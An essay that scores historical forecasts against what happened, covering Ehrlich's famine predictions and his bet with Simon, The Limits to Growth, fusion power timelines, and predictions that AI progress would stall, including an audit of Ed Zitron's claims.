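"Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, so Ehrlich's forecast for the 1970s was too high by a factor of about 60. Extending the deadline to the end of the 1980s raises the death toll only to about 4.9 million. Including the famine in Biafra, which began in 1969, raises it to 6.7 million.

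These totals are rough estimates that leave out smaller famines and deaths from long-term malnutrition. Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) repeats the Foundation's advice to treat its list as a catalog for drawing general conclusions. But no plausible correction would close a gap this large, and malnutrition deaths on the scale Ehrlich predicted would have raised the world death rate.

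A base rate would have produced a much better forecast than Ehrlich's. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970, or 13 million per decade. Projecting that rate forward would have overestimated deaths in the 1970s by a factor of about four. Ehrlich had reason to take the danger seriously, since a famine in China had killed some 30 million people or more only a few years before he wrote, but he had much less reason to expect many times more deaths than in any decade on record.

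Famine deaths have since fallen to about 1.7 million per decade, or fewer than 9 million in total from 1970 to 2022, even though the world's population more than doubled. A forecaster today who used the earlier century as the reference class would expect about eight times as many deaths as one who used the later period. The later period is probably the better guide, though an imperfect one. The Foundation reports that famine killed as many people in a recent five-year period as in all of 1990 to 2000, and it expects the war in Sudan to add to the toll.

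The famines that did happen in the 1970s also give little support to Ehrlich's reasoning. The largest was in Bangladesh in 1974, after severe floods. Our World in Data reports that food prices soared there although food production had not dropped significantly. One explanation is that people expected a shortage and caused one by buying up rice. In Cambodia, where 1.2 million died, the Khmer Rouge government forced people onto collective farms and starved them. Worldwide, food available per person has increased greatly since then. Most famines now result from war or governments that keep food from reaching people.

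### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep making resources more plentiful. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to a bet, and Ehrlich, advised by the scientists John Harte and John Holdren, chose five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet covered $200 worth of each at 1980 prices. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich and his partners would pay it if they cost less.

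The world gained more than 800 million people during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07 because the basket had lost more than half its value.

Many people have treated the result as proof that resources are not running out. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tested this by imagining that Simon and Ehrlich had made the same bet in every year since 1900. They used the same five metals, with equal amounts of money in each, and real prices up to 2008:

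| | Bets lasting 10 years | Bets lasting 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bets | 99 | 84 |
| Share that Ehrlich would have won | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| Ehrlich's average return | 12.8% | 15.0% |

Kiel and colleagues conclude that Ehrlich lost the bet through bad luck. He would have won from most starting dates, but he bet in 1980, at the start of one of the 15 worst ten-year periods for the metals.

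Simon's win was therefore weak evidence for his theory. Suppose his theory gave him an 80 percent chance of winning a ten-year bet, while the record since 1900 gave him a 38.4 percent chance. His win then favors the theory by a Bayes factor of only 2.1, which would raise someone's confidence in the theory from 50 to 68 percent.

The rerun is also weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it looks. The 99 bets overlap heavily, as the port engineers' stall forecasts do, and the data contain only about ten separate decades. If each decade were a coin toss, Ehrlich would win six or more of them 38 percent of the time. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won five of the 20th century's ten decades by large margins, and would also have won a single bet on the whole century.

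Ehrlich's average return depends heavily on one ten-year window. In a draft of their paper, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) used prices only up to 2007, and the average ten-year return was 10.5 percent. Adding 2008 raised it to 12.8 percent. The one extra bet, which ran from 1998 to 2008, when metal prices were soaring, must have returned roughly 240 percent to move the average of 99 bets that much. A study that stopped a few years earlier would have shown better results for Simon.

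The price of metals is a poor measure of what the two men disagreed about, because it depends on recessions, cartels, wars and speculation as well as on scarcity. Ehrlich would have been wrong about famine even if he had won the bet. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski 2022) analyzes the bet as a short sale, in which an investor profits if a set of assets loses value. On that view, Simon took a large risk by letting Ehrlich choose the assets. A bet on dozens of resources would have tested Simon's theory better, because a glut of one metal would have mattered less.

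Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a second bet. *Truth Serum*, a post on the blog Bet On It, recounts that in 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets. Simon refused them all, saying they did not really concern human well-being. Critics thought he had lost his nerve. The two sides disagreed about what to measure, and a bet can settle a dispute only if both sides accept the measure beforehand.

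### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), a bestseller by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a conditional forecast with a deadline of 2072. It concluded that if existing growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits "sometime within the next one hundred years," and the most likely result would be a sudden decline in population and industry. It added that people could still change these trends and reach a stable, comfortable state. The book therefore doesn't belong in lists of failed predictions, where it often appears next to *The Population Bomb*.

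*The Limits to Growth*, by Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model called World3, which links population, industry, farming, resources and pollution. In the model, more industry leads to more investment and more people lead to more births, so industry and population both grow exponentially until something stops them. In the standard scenario, as mines and wells are depleted, industry has to spend more of its capital on extracting resources, which leaves less for farms, hospitals and new factories. Output then falls, and population falls later.

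The 1972 book included 12 scenarios. Later researchers have concentrated on four:

- **Business as usual:** society collapses because resources run short.
- **Business as usual with twice the resources:** growth lasts longer, but pollution causes a collapse.
- **Comprehensive technology:** rapid innovation prevents a collapse, but its rising cost eventually causes a milder decline.
- **Stabilized world:** people also choose smaller families and limit industrial output, and living standards stay high.

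The declines in *The Limits to Growth* begin after 2000 in every scenario, but critics often say the book predicted that resources would run out by 1990. Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth*, traces this mistake to a 1972 review and shows that even the United Nations Environment Programme later repeated it.

Economists had a better objection, which was that World3, like Hubbert's curve, had no prices, so scarcity did not encourage anyone to find substitutes. Meadows and colleagues could reply that some of their scenarios assumed much faster innovation than in the past. That answers the claim that they ignored technology, but leaves open whether high prices would produce enough new technology in time.

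By about 1990 it was clear that there were more fossil fuels than the standard scenario had assumed. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, then argued that pollution, especially greenhouse gases, would end growth instead. Keeping a conclusion while changing the reason for it is cause for suspicion, but Randers did not invent the new reason to save the theory, since the original book included a scenario with doubled resources in which pollution ended growth.

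In 2021 Herrington compared the four scenarios with data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. She used the 2004 version of World3 and data series ending between 2015 and 2020. For each variable, she identified the scenario that came closest, if it fell within set margins of error, and she allowed ties. Comprehensive technology was closest for seven variables, business as usual with doubled resources for six, plain business as usual for four, and stabilized world for three. For two variables, no scenario was close enough.

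Herrington points out that before 2020, World3's scenarios barely differ, and the two that best fit real data hardly differ at all. One of those two ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline, so the data so far don't favor collapse over decline. The same data would fit a forecast of steady growth fairly well, since the important variables had not yet turned down. The comparison also tests only the last few decades, because the model's designers had adjusted it to match conditions up to about 1990.

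Nebel and colleagues used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to match about 50 years of data, which reduced the overall error by 18 percent compared with the business-as-usual scenario. The new version still produces a collapse, between 2024 and 2030, because of resource depletion, but pollution peaks about 50 years later than before.

Some of the adjusted values are hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, and labor force participation rose from 75 percent to 102 percent, which is impossible. This suggests that the adjustments made the curves fit without making the model more realistic. The model also fit the data on food and human welfare less well than before. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peaks. If industrial output is still growing in 2031, that will count against their version of the model, but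 the 1972 forecast will still have 41 years left.

### Did the warnings prevent the famines?

A warning can turn out wrong because people act on it. If Ehrlich's readers had prevented the famines he predicted, a tally of failed predictions would count a very useful forecast as a mistake. The opposite is a self-fulfilling forecast, which the chip industry's roadmaps may have been.

The best test case is the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice through Asia and Latin America from the 1960s. With fertilizer and irrigation, the new varieties greatly increased harvests. According to the PaperBackSwap profile, Ehrlich conceded that he had underestimated their effect. He also argued that famine had been less severe partly because birth rates fell, as he had urged.

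The simplest version of this defense fails because *The Population Bomb* came out in 1968, after the events it would need to have caused. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug began work on wheat in Mexico in 1944. In 1966, the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released its most famous rice variety, and India imported thousands of tons of Borlaug's wheat seed.

Lower birth rates could not have made much difference by 1980 either. If the book had prevented a tenth of all births in the 1970s, the world would have had about 120 million fewer small children in 1980, a reduction of less than 3 percent in a population of more than 4.4 billion.

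A broader version of the defense is more plausible. People had feared famine in Asia long before Ehrlich wrote, and that fear was one reason American foundations paid for crop research. But it is hard to show how much the warnings mattered, because a historian would have to know what everyone involved would have done without them. India had terrible harvests in 1965 and 1966 and depended on American grain, so its government had strong reasons to try new seeds whatever anyone was forecasting. Scientists and seed companies also had their own reasons to develop better crops.

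It is just as hard to say how many deaths the new crops prevented. Our World in Data attributes the decline of famine to higher yields, but also to trade, better transport and health care, less poverty, the spread of democracy and fewer large wars. Some of these other changes would have reduced famine even if yields had grown more slowly.

Even if the warnings did cause the Green Revolution, Ehrlich's forecast was still wrong, because he had considered such a response and predicted that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now." The defense works better for *The Limits to Growth*, which described what would happen if nothing changed and urged people to change course.

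A danger that people averted, unlike one that never existed, may return, and past success is evidence only that people can deal with it when they try. The growth of harvests since the 1960s has depended on continued plant breeding, fertilizer and irrigation. A forecaster who expects that growth to continue for the next few decades should check whether governments and companies are still paying for them, and should not assume that they will keep doing so if everyone concludes from the failed forecasts that famine was never a threat.

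## Fusion power, where the optimists kept failing

Most failed forecasts about fusion power came from people who expected it to arrive. A forecaster who treats a streak of failed skeptics as evidence that a trend will continue should also count the failures of these optimists as evidence.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be very hot, above 100 million degrees in many designs. It must also be dense enough for the nuclei to collide often, and hold its heat long enough for the collisions to release useful energy. Physicists multiply density, temperature and the time the fuel holds its heat to get the *triple product*, a rough measure of how close an experiment is to producing useful energy. The *gain* is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered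 to the fuel, and *scientific breakeven* is a gain of 1. *Net electricity*, where a plant generates more electricity than it uses, requires a higher gain. Suppose a plant's heating system delivers half of the electricity it draws to the fuel, and its turbines turn 40 percent of all the heat leaving the fuel back into electricity. The plant then needs a gain of 4 just to power its heating system. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, estimate that practical power would require a gain of about 20 if magnets hold the fuel in place, and about 100 if lasers compress it.

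### Seventy years of forecasts

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha made one of the earliest forecasts of fusion power in 1955, when he opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints another from 1968. The American government set out dates in the Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes the targets that followed, and Barry Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* quotes several from the press. Two forecasts from 2026 come from World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) and *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026).

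| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | People will learn to control fusion energy within two decades | 1975 | Missed | Geneva address |
| 1968 | David Rose, MIT | Development could start within 5 years, and power might reach the grid 20 to 30 years later | 1993–2003 | Missed | Science News |
| 1976 | US energy agency | Demonstration reactor, given aggressive funding | 1998 | Missed, without the funding | Energy Research and Development Administration |
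| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration plant after a 20-year, $20 billion program | About 2000 | Missed, without the program | Dean |
| 1990 | Federal advisory panel | Demonstration plant, if the budget nearly doubled by 1996 | 2025 | Missed, without the budget | Dean |
| 1992 | Unnamed experts | Successful demonstration in 25 to 40 years | 2017–2032 | Still open | Barry Popik |
| 2014 | Lockheed Martin | Compact fusion device in less than a decade | 2024 | Missed | Barry Popik |
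| 2015 | MIT researchers | Compact reactor in as little as a decade | 2025 at the earliest | Missed the earliest date | Barry Popik |
| 2026 | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | 400-megawatt plant on the grid | Early 2030s | Still open | World Nuclear News |
| 2026 | Rodney Brooks | Practical fusion power increasingly likely in 10 to 20 years | 2036–2046 | Still open | Brooks |

The optimists' forecasts deserve to be scored as carefully as those of the Moore's law skeptics. Rose said only that fusion "might" take 20 to 30 years, the MIT researchers gave a best case, and Congress and the 1990 panel set targets that depended on funding. Bhabha's is the only forecast that had no hedge or condition and clearly failed, though Lockheed's plan comes close.

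Forecasts of fusion power came before the joke that fusion is 30 years away and always will be. The earliest printed example of the joke Barry Popik found is from 1990, when the physicist Robert Park told Business Week that people had been saying it, "except now, it seems to be 60 years away."

The most systematic collection of forecasts of fusion power covers 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. Its compilers searched for phrases such as "years away," recorded each publication's expected wait, and fitted curves to the results. On the best-fitting curve, the expected wait for the first fusion electricity was 19.3 years in about 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. The compilers concluded that the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away is technically wrong, since the expected wait has recently been getting shorter.

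If the forecasts had been accurate, the predicted wait for fusion power would have shrunk by ten years every decade. Adding each predicted wait to the year of the forecast gives expected dates of about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The date slipped by 19 years in the first decade and ten in the second, and did not move in the third. That last result is encouraging but weak, because a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends. The compilers also admit that they may have missed some publications, and they counted repeated old estimates as new ones.

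In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) draws on 60 years in the field to make the joke more exact. In his experience, the promised wait has always matched the age of the research, growing from 10 years to 20 and then to 30. This is the Lindy effect applied to a lack of success. Fusion research is now about 75 years old, so Gott's formula, which uses only its age, gives an 88 percent chance of at least 10 more years without a power plant and a 79 percent chance of at least 20.

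### The 1976 plan

The American planners of 1976 described five possible programs, which they called Logics, and made a separate estimate of when each could produce a demonstration reactor.

| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
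| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

A slower program would not have saved money overall, because it would have had to pay its running costs for more years. Money was not the only condition, either. Even with Logic III's funding, the date for a reactor of the leading design, the *tokamak*, ranged from 1995 to 2005 depending on how the physics and engineering turned out. (A tokamak holds its fuel in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field.)

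The government never provided the money. For 1990, Logic III called for $746 million and Logic II for $613 million, both in 1978 dollars. The actual budget that year was $318 million, worth less than $200 million in 1978 dollars. This was closest to Logic I, and the planners had warned that a practical system "might never be built" under that plan.

Dean blames politics. In October 1980 President Carter signed the law endorsing a demonstration plant. A few months later President Reagan declared the energy crisis over, and the government never carried out the law. Congress later ordered the closure of the country's largest tokamak and withdrew from ITER, the international project to build a much bigger one.

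### When the condition is never met

The planners forecast a reactor by 1998 if they received a certain budget. They received less, so the lack of a reactor in 1998 is no evidence against their forecast, just as nobody wins or loses a bet on a horse race if the organizers cancel the race.

This defense can protect almost any forecast, because a forecaster can attach a condition too expensive to be met and never be proved wrong. Most people who asked about fusion wanted to know when it would arrive, which depended partly on whether Congress would pay. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance of full funding, a 60 percent chance of meeting the date with it, and a 2 percent chance without it. The chance of a reactor by 1998 was then about 14 percent (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02). A utility that took 1998 as the likely date would have been badly misled, even if the plan was technically sound.

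Funding can also depend on results, since legislators tend to lose patience with disappointing projects. If slow progress caused the cuts, the cuts can't fully excuse it. Dean's account suggests that politics mattered more in the early 1980s, because other energy research lost money at the same time. But Dean also chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, so he has a stake in the answer. The view that progress depends on funding is still common in the field. One researcher told Gizmodo that progress will come "in proportion to resources and funding," whether it takes one decade or five.

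The machines that did get their money are a better test. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), which the planners expected to start in mid-1981, started in December 1982. It first ran on a full deuterium-tritium mixture in 1993, and its best gain was 0.28. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is stronger evidence. In 2004 Dean reported that its target date for ignition, the point at which its fuel would release more energy than the laser delivered, was about 2010. The government paid for the laser, but NIF didn't reach ignition until December 2022.

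The fairest score for the 1998 forecast is therefore "void." But well-funded fusion machines have often run late, so Logic III would probably have missed its date too.

### Progress between the missed dates

While the forecasts were failing, the experiments improved enormously. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, compiled published results from dozens of machines. For tokamaks, the triple product rose as follows:

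| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Multiple of the 1969 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 160 |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1,200 |
| 1991 | JET, Britain | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 30,500 |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 39,500 |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER, France | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 370,000 |

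From 1969 to 1995 the record doubled about every 1.7 years, faster than the number of transistors on a chip. Then the growth stopped, and TFTR's record for tokamaks still stood 30 years later, in August 2025. Someone who had extrapolated the growth from 1969 to 1976 would have expected a tokamak to reach ITER's projected level in about 1987. A skeptic who predicted a stall in the mid-1990s would have been right. Few people remember fusion as an exponential trend that ended.

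Progress stalled partly because nobody finished the next, larger tokamak. The stall also depends on the measure, because the triple product does not translate directly into gain. TFTR's record triple product came from exceptionally high temperatures, but JET achieved the best gain of any tokamak, 0.63, in 1997. JET's last campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, were aimed at longer pulses rather than at beating either record.

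The laser results kept improving. NIF's yield rose from 14 kilojoules in a 2013 experiment to 170 in February 2021, then jumped to 1,300 that August, as the fusion reactions began to heat the surrounding fuel. On December 5, 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.1, a gain of about 1.5. By April 2025 NIF had passed breakeven eight times. The last of these shots set a record of 8.6 megajoules, a gain of 4.13, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes to a better target and better delivery of the laser energy.

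NIF is still a long way from a power plant. *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) puts the electricity used for the 2022 shot at 300 to 400 megajoules, about 100 times what the fusion released. The laser's main purpose is nuclear weapons research, so its builders had little reason to make it efficient. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that damage to the laser's optics had forced a temporary limit on its energy. In April 2026 the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, approved a project to make the laser more powerful (NNSA, 2026). The upgrade would add 20 percent to the laser's energy and could raise yields to 30 megajoules or more, according to *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026). A yield of 30 megajoules would still be less than a tenth of the electricity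 used for each shot.

The next important test for tokamaks is SPARC, a compact machine that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. The company, which was finishing assembly in August 2026, predicts a gain above 10. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, expects SPARC to be the second machine, after NIF, to pass breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 paper projected results from SPARC in 2027 and from ITER in 2039, both later than in their earlier paper. SPARC will not generate electricity, but the company plans to do so with ARC, a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia.

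Commonwealth has raised $4 billion, according to World Nuclear News, and the company says that is about 30 percent of all the money fusion companies have raised. Many of its rivals are much further from breakeven. In Wurzel and Hsu's tables, Zap Energy's best triple product is less than 1/600 of TFTR's, and General Fusion's is less than 1/4,000. Companies choose such designs in the hope that the reactors will be cheaper to build and run, which matters as much as gain to a business selling electricity.

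### What failed optimists imply

Someone who dismisses the next skeptic of Moore's law because the earlier ones were wrong should, by the same reasoning, dismiss the next fusion company. The skeptics, who expected growth to end, and the fusion optimists, who expected fusion power to arrive, both predicted a change that did not come on time. A forecaster who bet on things staying as they were would have beaten both.

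Fusion optimists who have repeatedly missed their deadlines and people who have repeatedly predicted a stall that didn't come equally deserve less trust when they make new predictions. To conclude that fusion power is now less likely ever to arrive, a forecaster needs to compare the possible explanations for the delay.

Suppose a forecaster in the early 1950s considered three possibilities. Fusion might be fairly easy, with a 5 percent chance of arriving each year. It might be hard, with a 1 percent chance each year, or it might never be practical. The table shows how the forecaster's probabilities should change after 75 years without a power plant. The last column also accounts for experimental progress, assuming this progress was three times as likely if fusion can become practical as if it can't.

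| Possibility | At the start | After 75 years without a plant | Also counting the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 45% | 3% | 4% |
| Hard | 45% | 66% | 83% |
| Never practical | 10% | 31% | 13% |

The long wait is strong evidence that fusion is hard rather than easy, with a Bayes factor of 22. It favors "never" over "hard" by a factor of only about 2, because a long wait is unsurprising in either case. Progress in fusion then cancels most of the gain for "never". The starting probabilities are invented, and someone who began with more doubt would end with more. As with the failed skeptics, the number of missed deadlines matters to the calculation only if the forecasters knew something others did not.

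In this example, the chance of fusion power within the next ten years falls from 22 percent at the start to 9 percent now. That is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the yearly chance never rises, even as experiments get closer to success. A machine that passes breakeven should raise that chance.

The missed dates are more useful for correcting deadlines. In the collection of 45 publications, straight lines fitted to the forecasts show the expected wait for fusion shrinking by only 2.5 to 4.3 years per decade, depending on whether the milestone was the first electricity or a commercial plant. At that rate, a promised wait of six years would take 14 to 24 years. ARC is due in the early 2030s, so this correction suggests a date between about 2040 and 2050. The correction is crude because it treats a company with a machine in final assembly the same as an academic forecasting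 the distant future. If SPARC passes breakeven on schedule, a smaller correction to Commonwealth's dates will be justified. Even then, the company's engineers would have to show that a plant can make its own tritium, withstand years of radiation and sell electricity at a competitive price.

NIF shows the danger of concluding that a late technology will never arrive. In February 2021 its ignition was more than ten years overdue, and its best shot had reached 9 percent of breakeven. It passed breakeven 22 months later. Brooks draws a similar lesson, "Things don't work until they do," from the history of steam power, though he is usually hard on technological hype.

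Believers in Moore's law or AI may reply that fusion is a special case, though AI optimists have missed deadlines too. They can point to fusion's low budgets or the cost of building each new machine. Those are good reasons to treat it differently, but they come from studying the technology, not from counting failed forecasts. A skeptic who points to the size of atoms or the price of a chip factory is using the same kind of evidence, and counting earlier skeptics' mistakes does not rebut it.

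## Forecasts that artificial intelligence would stall

Skeptics of artificial intelligence have been right twice. In the 1950s and 1960s researchers wrote programs that proved theorems and played checkers, and the field's founders expected machines to match people soon. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do," according to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects optimistic forecasts. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

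In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI projects tended to succeed early and then get stuck. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reached a similar conclusion in a report for Britain's Science Research Council. AI programs searched through possible steps to a solution, but the number of possibilities grew exponentially with the size of the problem, so methods that worked on toy puzzles failed on real tasks. Britain stopped paying for most AI research, and American military funding fell too.

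The second slump followed a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. In 1984 Minsky and his colleague Roger Schank warned a meeting of AI researchers that enthusiasm had outrun results and that a collapse would follow. Three years later the market for the specialized computers that ran many of these programs collapsed. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover.

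Funding stalled during both slumps, as did progress toward general problem-solving, which nobody measured regularly. But chess programs kept improving, from amateur strength in the late 1960s to Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion in 1997. Simon and Allen Newell had predicted a computer champion by 1968, 29 years too early.

People who count failed predictions that AI would stall usually start around 2012, which leaves out both slumps. That year a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field switched to *deep learning*, which trains large networks on large amounts of data. Starting there is defensible because Lighthill was judging a different method, but he was right about that method, and deep learning could also have limits.

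### Forecasts of a stall since 2012

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has been the most persistent skeptic of deep learning. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) reprints the central passages of his best-known article, from March 2022, and quotes technology executives who later expressed similar doubts. In *Looking Back at 2024*, Battelle (2024), a technology journalist, grades his own forecast from a year earlier.

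| Date | Forecaster | Wording | Measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Gary Marcus | "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon" | Progress toward real intelligence | No date or test to check |
| December 2019 | Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI | "at some point we're going to hit the wall" | Cost of the largest experiments | Companies paid for much larger ones |
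| March 2022 | Gary Marcus | "Deep learning is hitting a wall" | "Genuine comprehension" | Test scores rose quickly, but he had rejected such tests |
| December 2023 | John Battelle | "The AI party takes a pause" | Mostly press coverage in 2024 | Right by Battelle's own grading, wrong on test scores |
| November 2024 | Marc Andreessen, investor | Models are "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities" | What the leading models could do | Progress sped up |
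| February 2025 | Gary Marcus | "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI" | General intelligence from more data and computation alone | Defensible, but developers had already added other methods |

Pesenti gave the clearest reason. He told Wired that the cost of the leading experiments was rising tenfold every year and had reached seven figures, and that nobody could afford nine or ten. Less than three years later OpenAI trained GPT-4, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said had cost more than $100 million, a nine-figure sum. Like the lithography experts of 1977, Pesenti mistook what the industry was then prepared to do for a limit. He was right that costs could not keep growing tenfold a year, because a $5 million experiment in 2019 would then have cost $50 trillion by 2026. But progress in AI continued even though the growth in cost had to slow.

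Marcus's 2022 article is harder to score. He argued that what improved with scale, such as skill at predicting the next word, was not the "genuine comprehension" that AI needed. He also wrote that scaling laws were only observations that "might not hold forever," like Moore's law. Neither claim has a date, and the second is almost certainly true. The title, though, announced a wall in the present tense, and most readers took it as a forecast. On the tests researchers use, that forecast was wrong within a year or so. Marcus can fairly reply that he had rejected those tests in advance, but he offered no other test that could have proved him wrong.

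The reports in late 2024 that progress was stalling had better evidence. Battelle cites newspaper stories that OpenAI's next model was behind schedule and that websites were closing off their data to AI developers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told a conference that the field had reached "peak data." Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed the debate about whether scaling had reached a limit, saying that scaling laws were "not physical laws."

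Battelle declared the forecast of a pause correct on December 23, 2024. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced o3, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. It raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2 percent to 24 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Sutskever could still have been right that data was running short. As with peak oil, a shortage of one input led developers to use more of another, in this case computation while the model answers.

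METR, an organization that tests AI systems, provides the most direct evidence against a stall. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured in hours of skilled human work. Williams reports that the horizon at 50 percent reliability has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. On this measure, growth accelerated while many people thought it was ending.

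By February 2025 Marcus had narrowed his claim. He accepted that reasoning models would help "at least for a while," but noted that developers were demonstrating them mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and so generate unlimited practice material. He expected the method to work much less well on open-ended tasks. He also expected a financial correction, "possibly soon." His argument about checkable answers is his strongest, because he identifies a specific obstacle and predicts where progress should be slowest.

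Forecasts that name something AI will still be unable to do by a given date are rarer and easier to check. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a 2023 forecast by Jessica Taylor that AI would probably still fail in 2025 at some word puzzles that are easy for people, such as writing a 20-word sequence with a set pattern of repetitions. Taylor later marked it false, mostly because of reasoning models. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews a forecast of what AI would still be unable to do in Pokémon without extra help at the end of 2026. That forecast was also wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of the games in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June a newer Claude model finished another in about 50 hours.

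### Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026), Luu checked the record of Ed Zitron, the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had come across. Zitron runs a public relations firm and has a popular podcast and newsletter about the technology industry.

Luu got the idea from a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's failed predictions. Luu suspected that the poster might have chosen the worst ones, so Luu asked ChatGPT for a list that favored neither right nor wrong predictions, then read or skimmed the linked articles. Luu dropped some predictions that ChatGPT had misread, and others that were impossible to falsify or bound to come true. For example, the Reddit post counted Zitron as wrong because OpenAI had not collapsed within two years. But Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money. Luu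 left this prediction out because a company that spends more than it earns has few other options.

The audit compared the remaining claims with company results and other public facts. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company," but its revenue grew 22 percent in 2025. He wrote that someone at Google should have been fired for forecasting 500 million users for its Gemini assistant, which reached 750 million. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai 2026) quotes two more entries. Zitron thought the programming company Cursor could not plausibly sell for even $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He also answered "No later than Q2 2026" when asked when the AI bubble would pop.

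Luu found that Zitron had also said repeatedly in 2024 and 2025 that, for fundamental reasons, language models could not improve further. In December 2024 Zitron said that AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year," and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago." Luu did not score these last two statements because they describe the past, but both were false when Zitron made them.

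Luu concluded that Zitron had been wrong on "roughly everything." Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, points out that the wrong predictions run up to November 2025 and that most of the later ones are either unfalsifiable or not yet due. In *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron says he is "hesitant to make any direct timelines" for the collapse he expects.

The audit has weaknesses, and Luu admits most of them. Luu thinks the article almost certainly contains errors, and has already corrected one after a reader noticed that a prediction probably concerned GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. A better audit would have several people rate the predictions independently, but Luu worked alone and found much of the material exasperating. ChatGPT's list was also not a random sample and may have favored claims that were already notorious. Still, Zitron stated many of his predictions with near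 certainty, so even a few misses are damaging.

An audit of one person gives readers good reason to ignore Zitron's next forecast, but not to expect the opposite. Many of his predictions were also about money, and Luu points out that even if OpenAI and Anthropic both went bankrupt, the models they had built would still bring about a good deal of change. A reader quoted by Tsai defends Zitron's economic worries, arguing that customers may switch to cheap open models and leave investors with too many data centers. Zitron's failed forecasts do not settle whether this will happen.

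### Forecasts with dates and numbers

Panels of forecasters provide better evidence, because the organizers chose the questions in advance and everyone had to give a number. Hardly any of the forecasters predicted a stall, but they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

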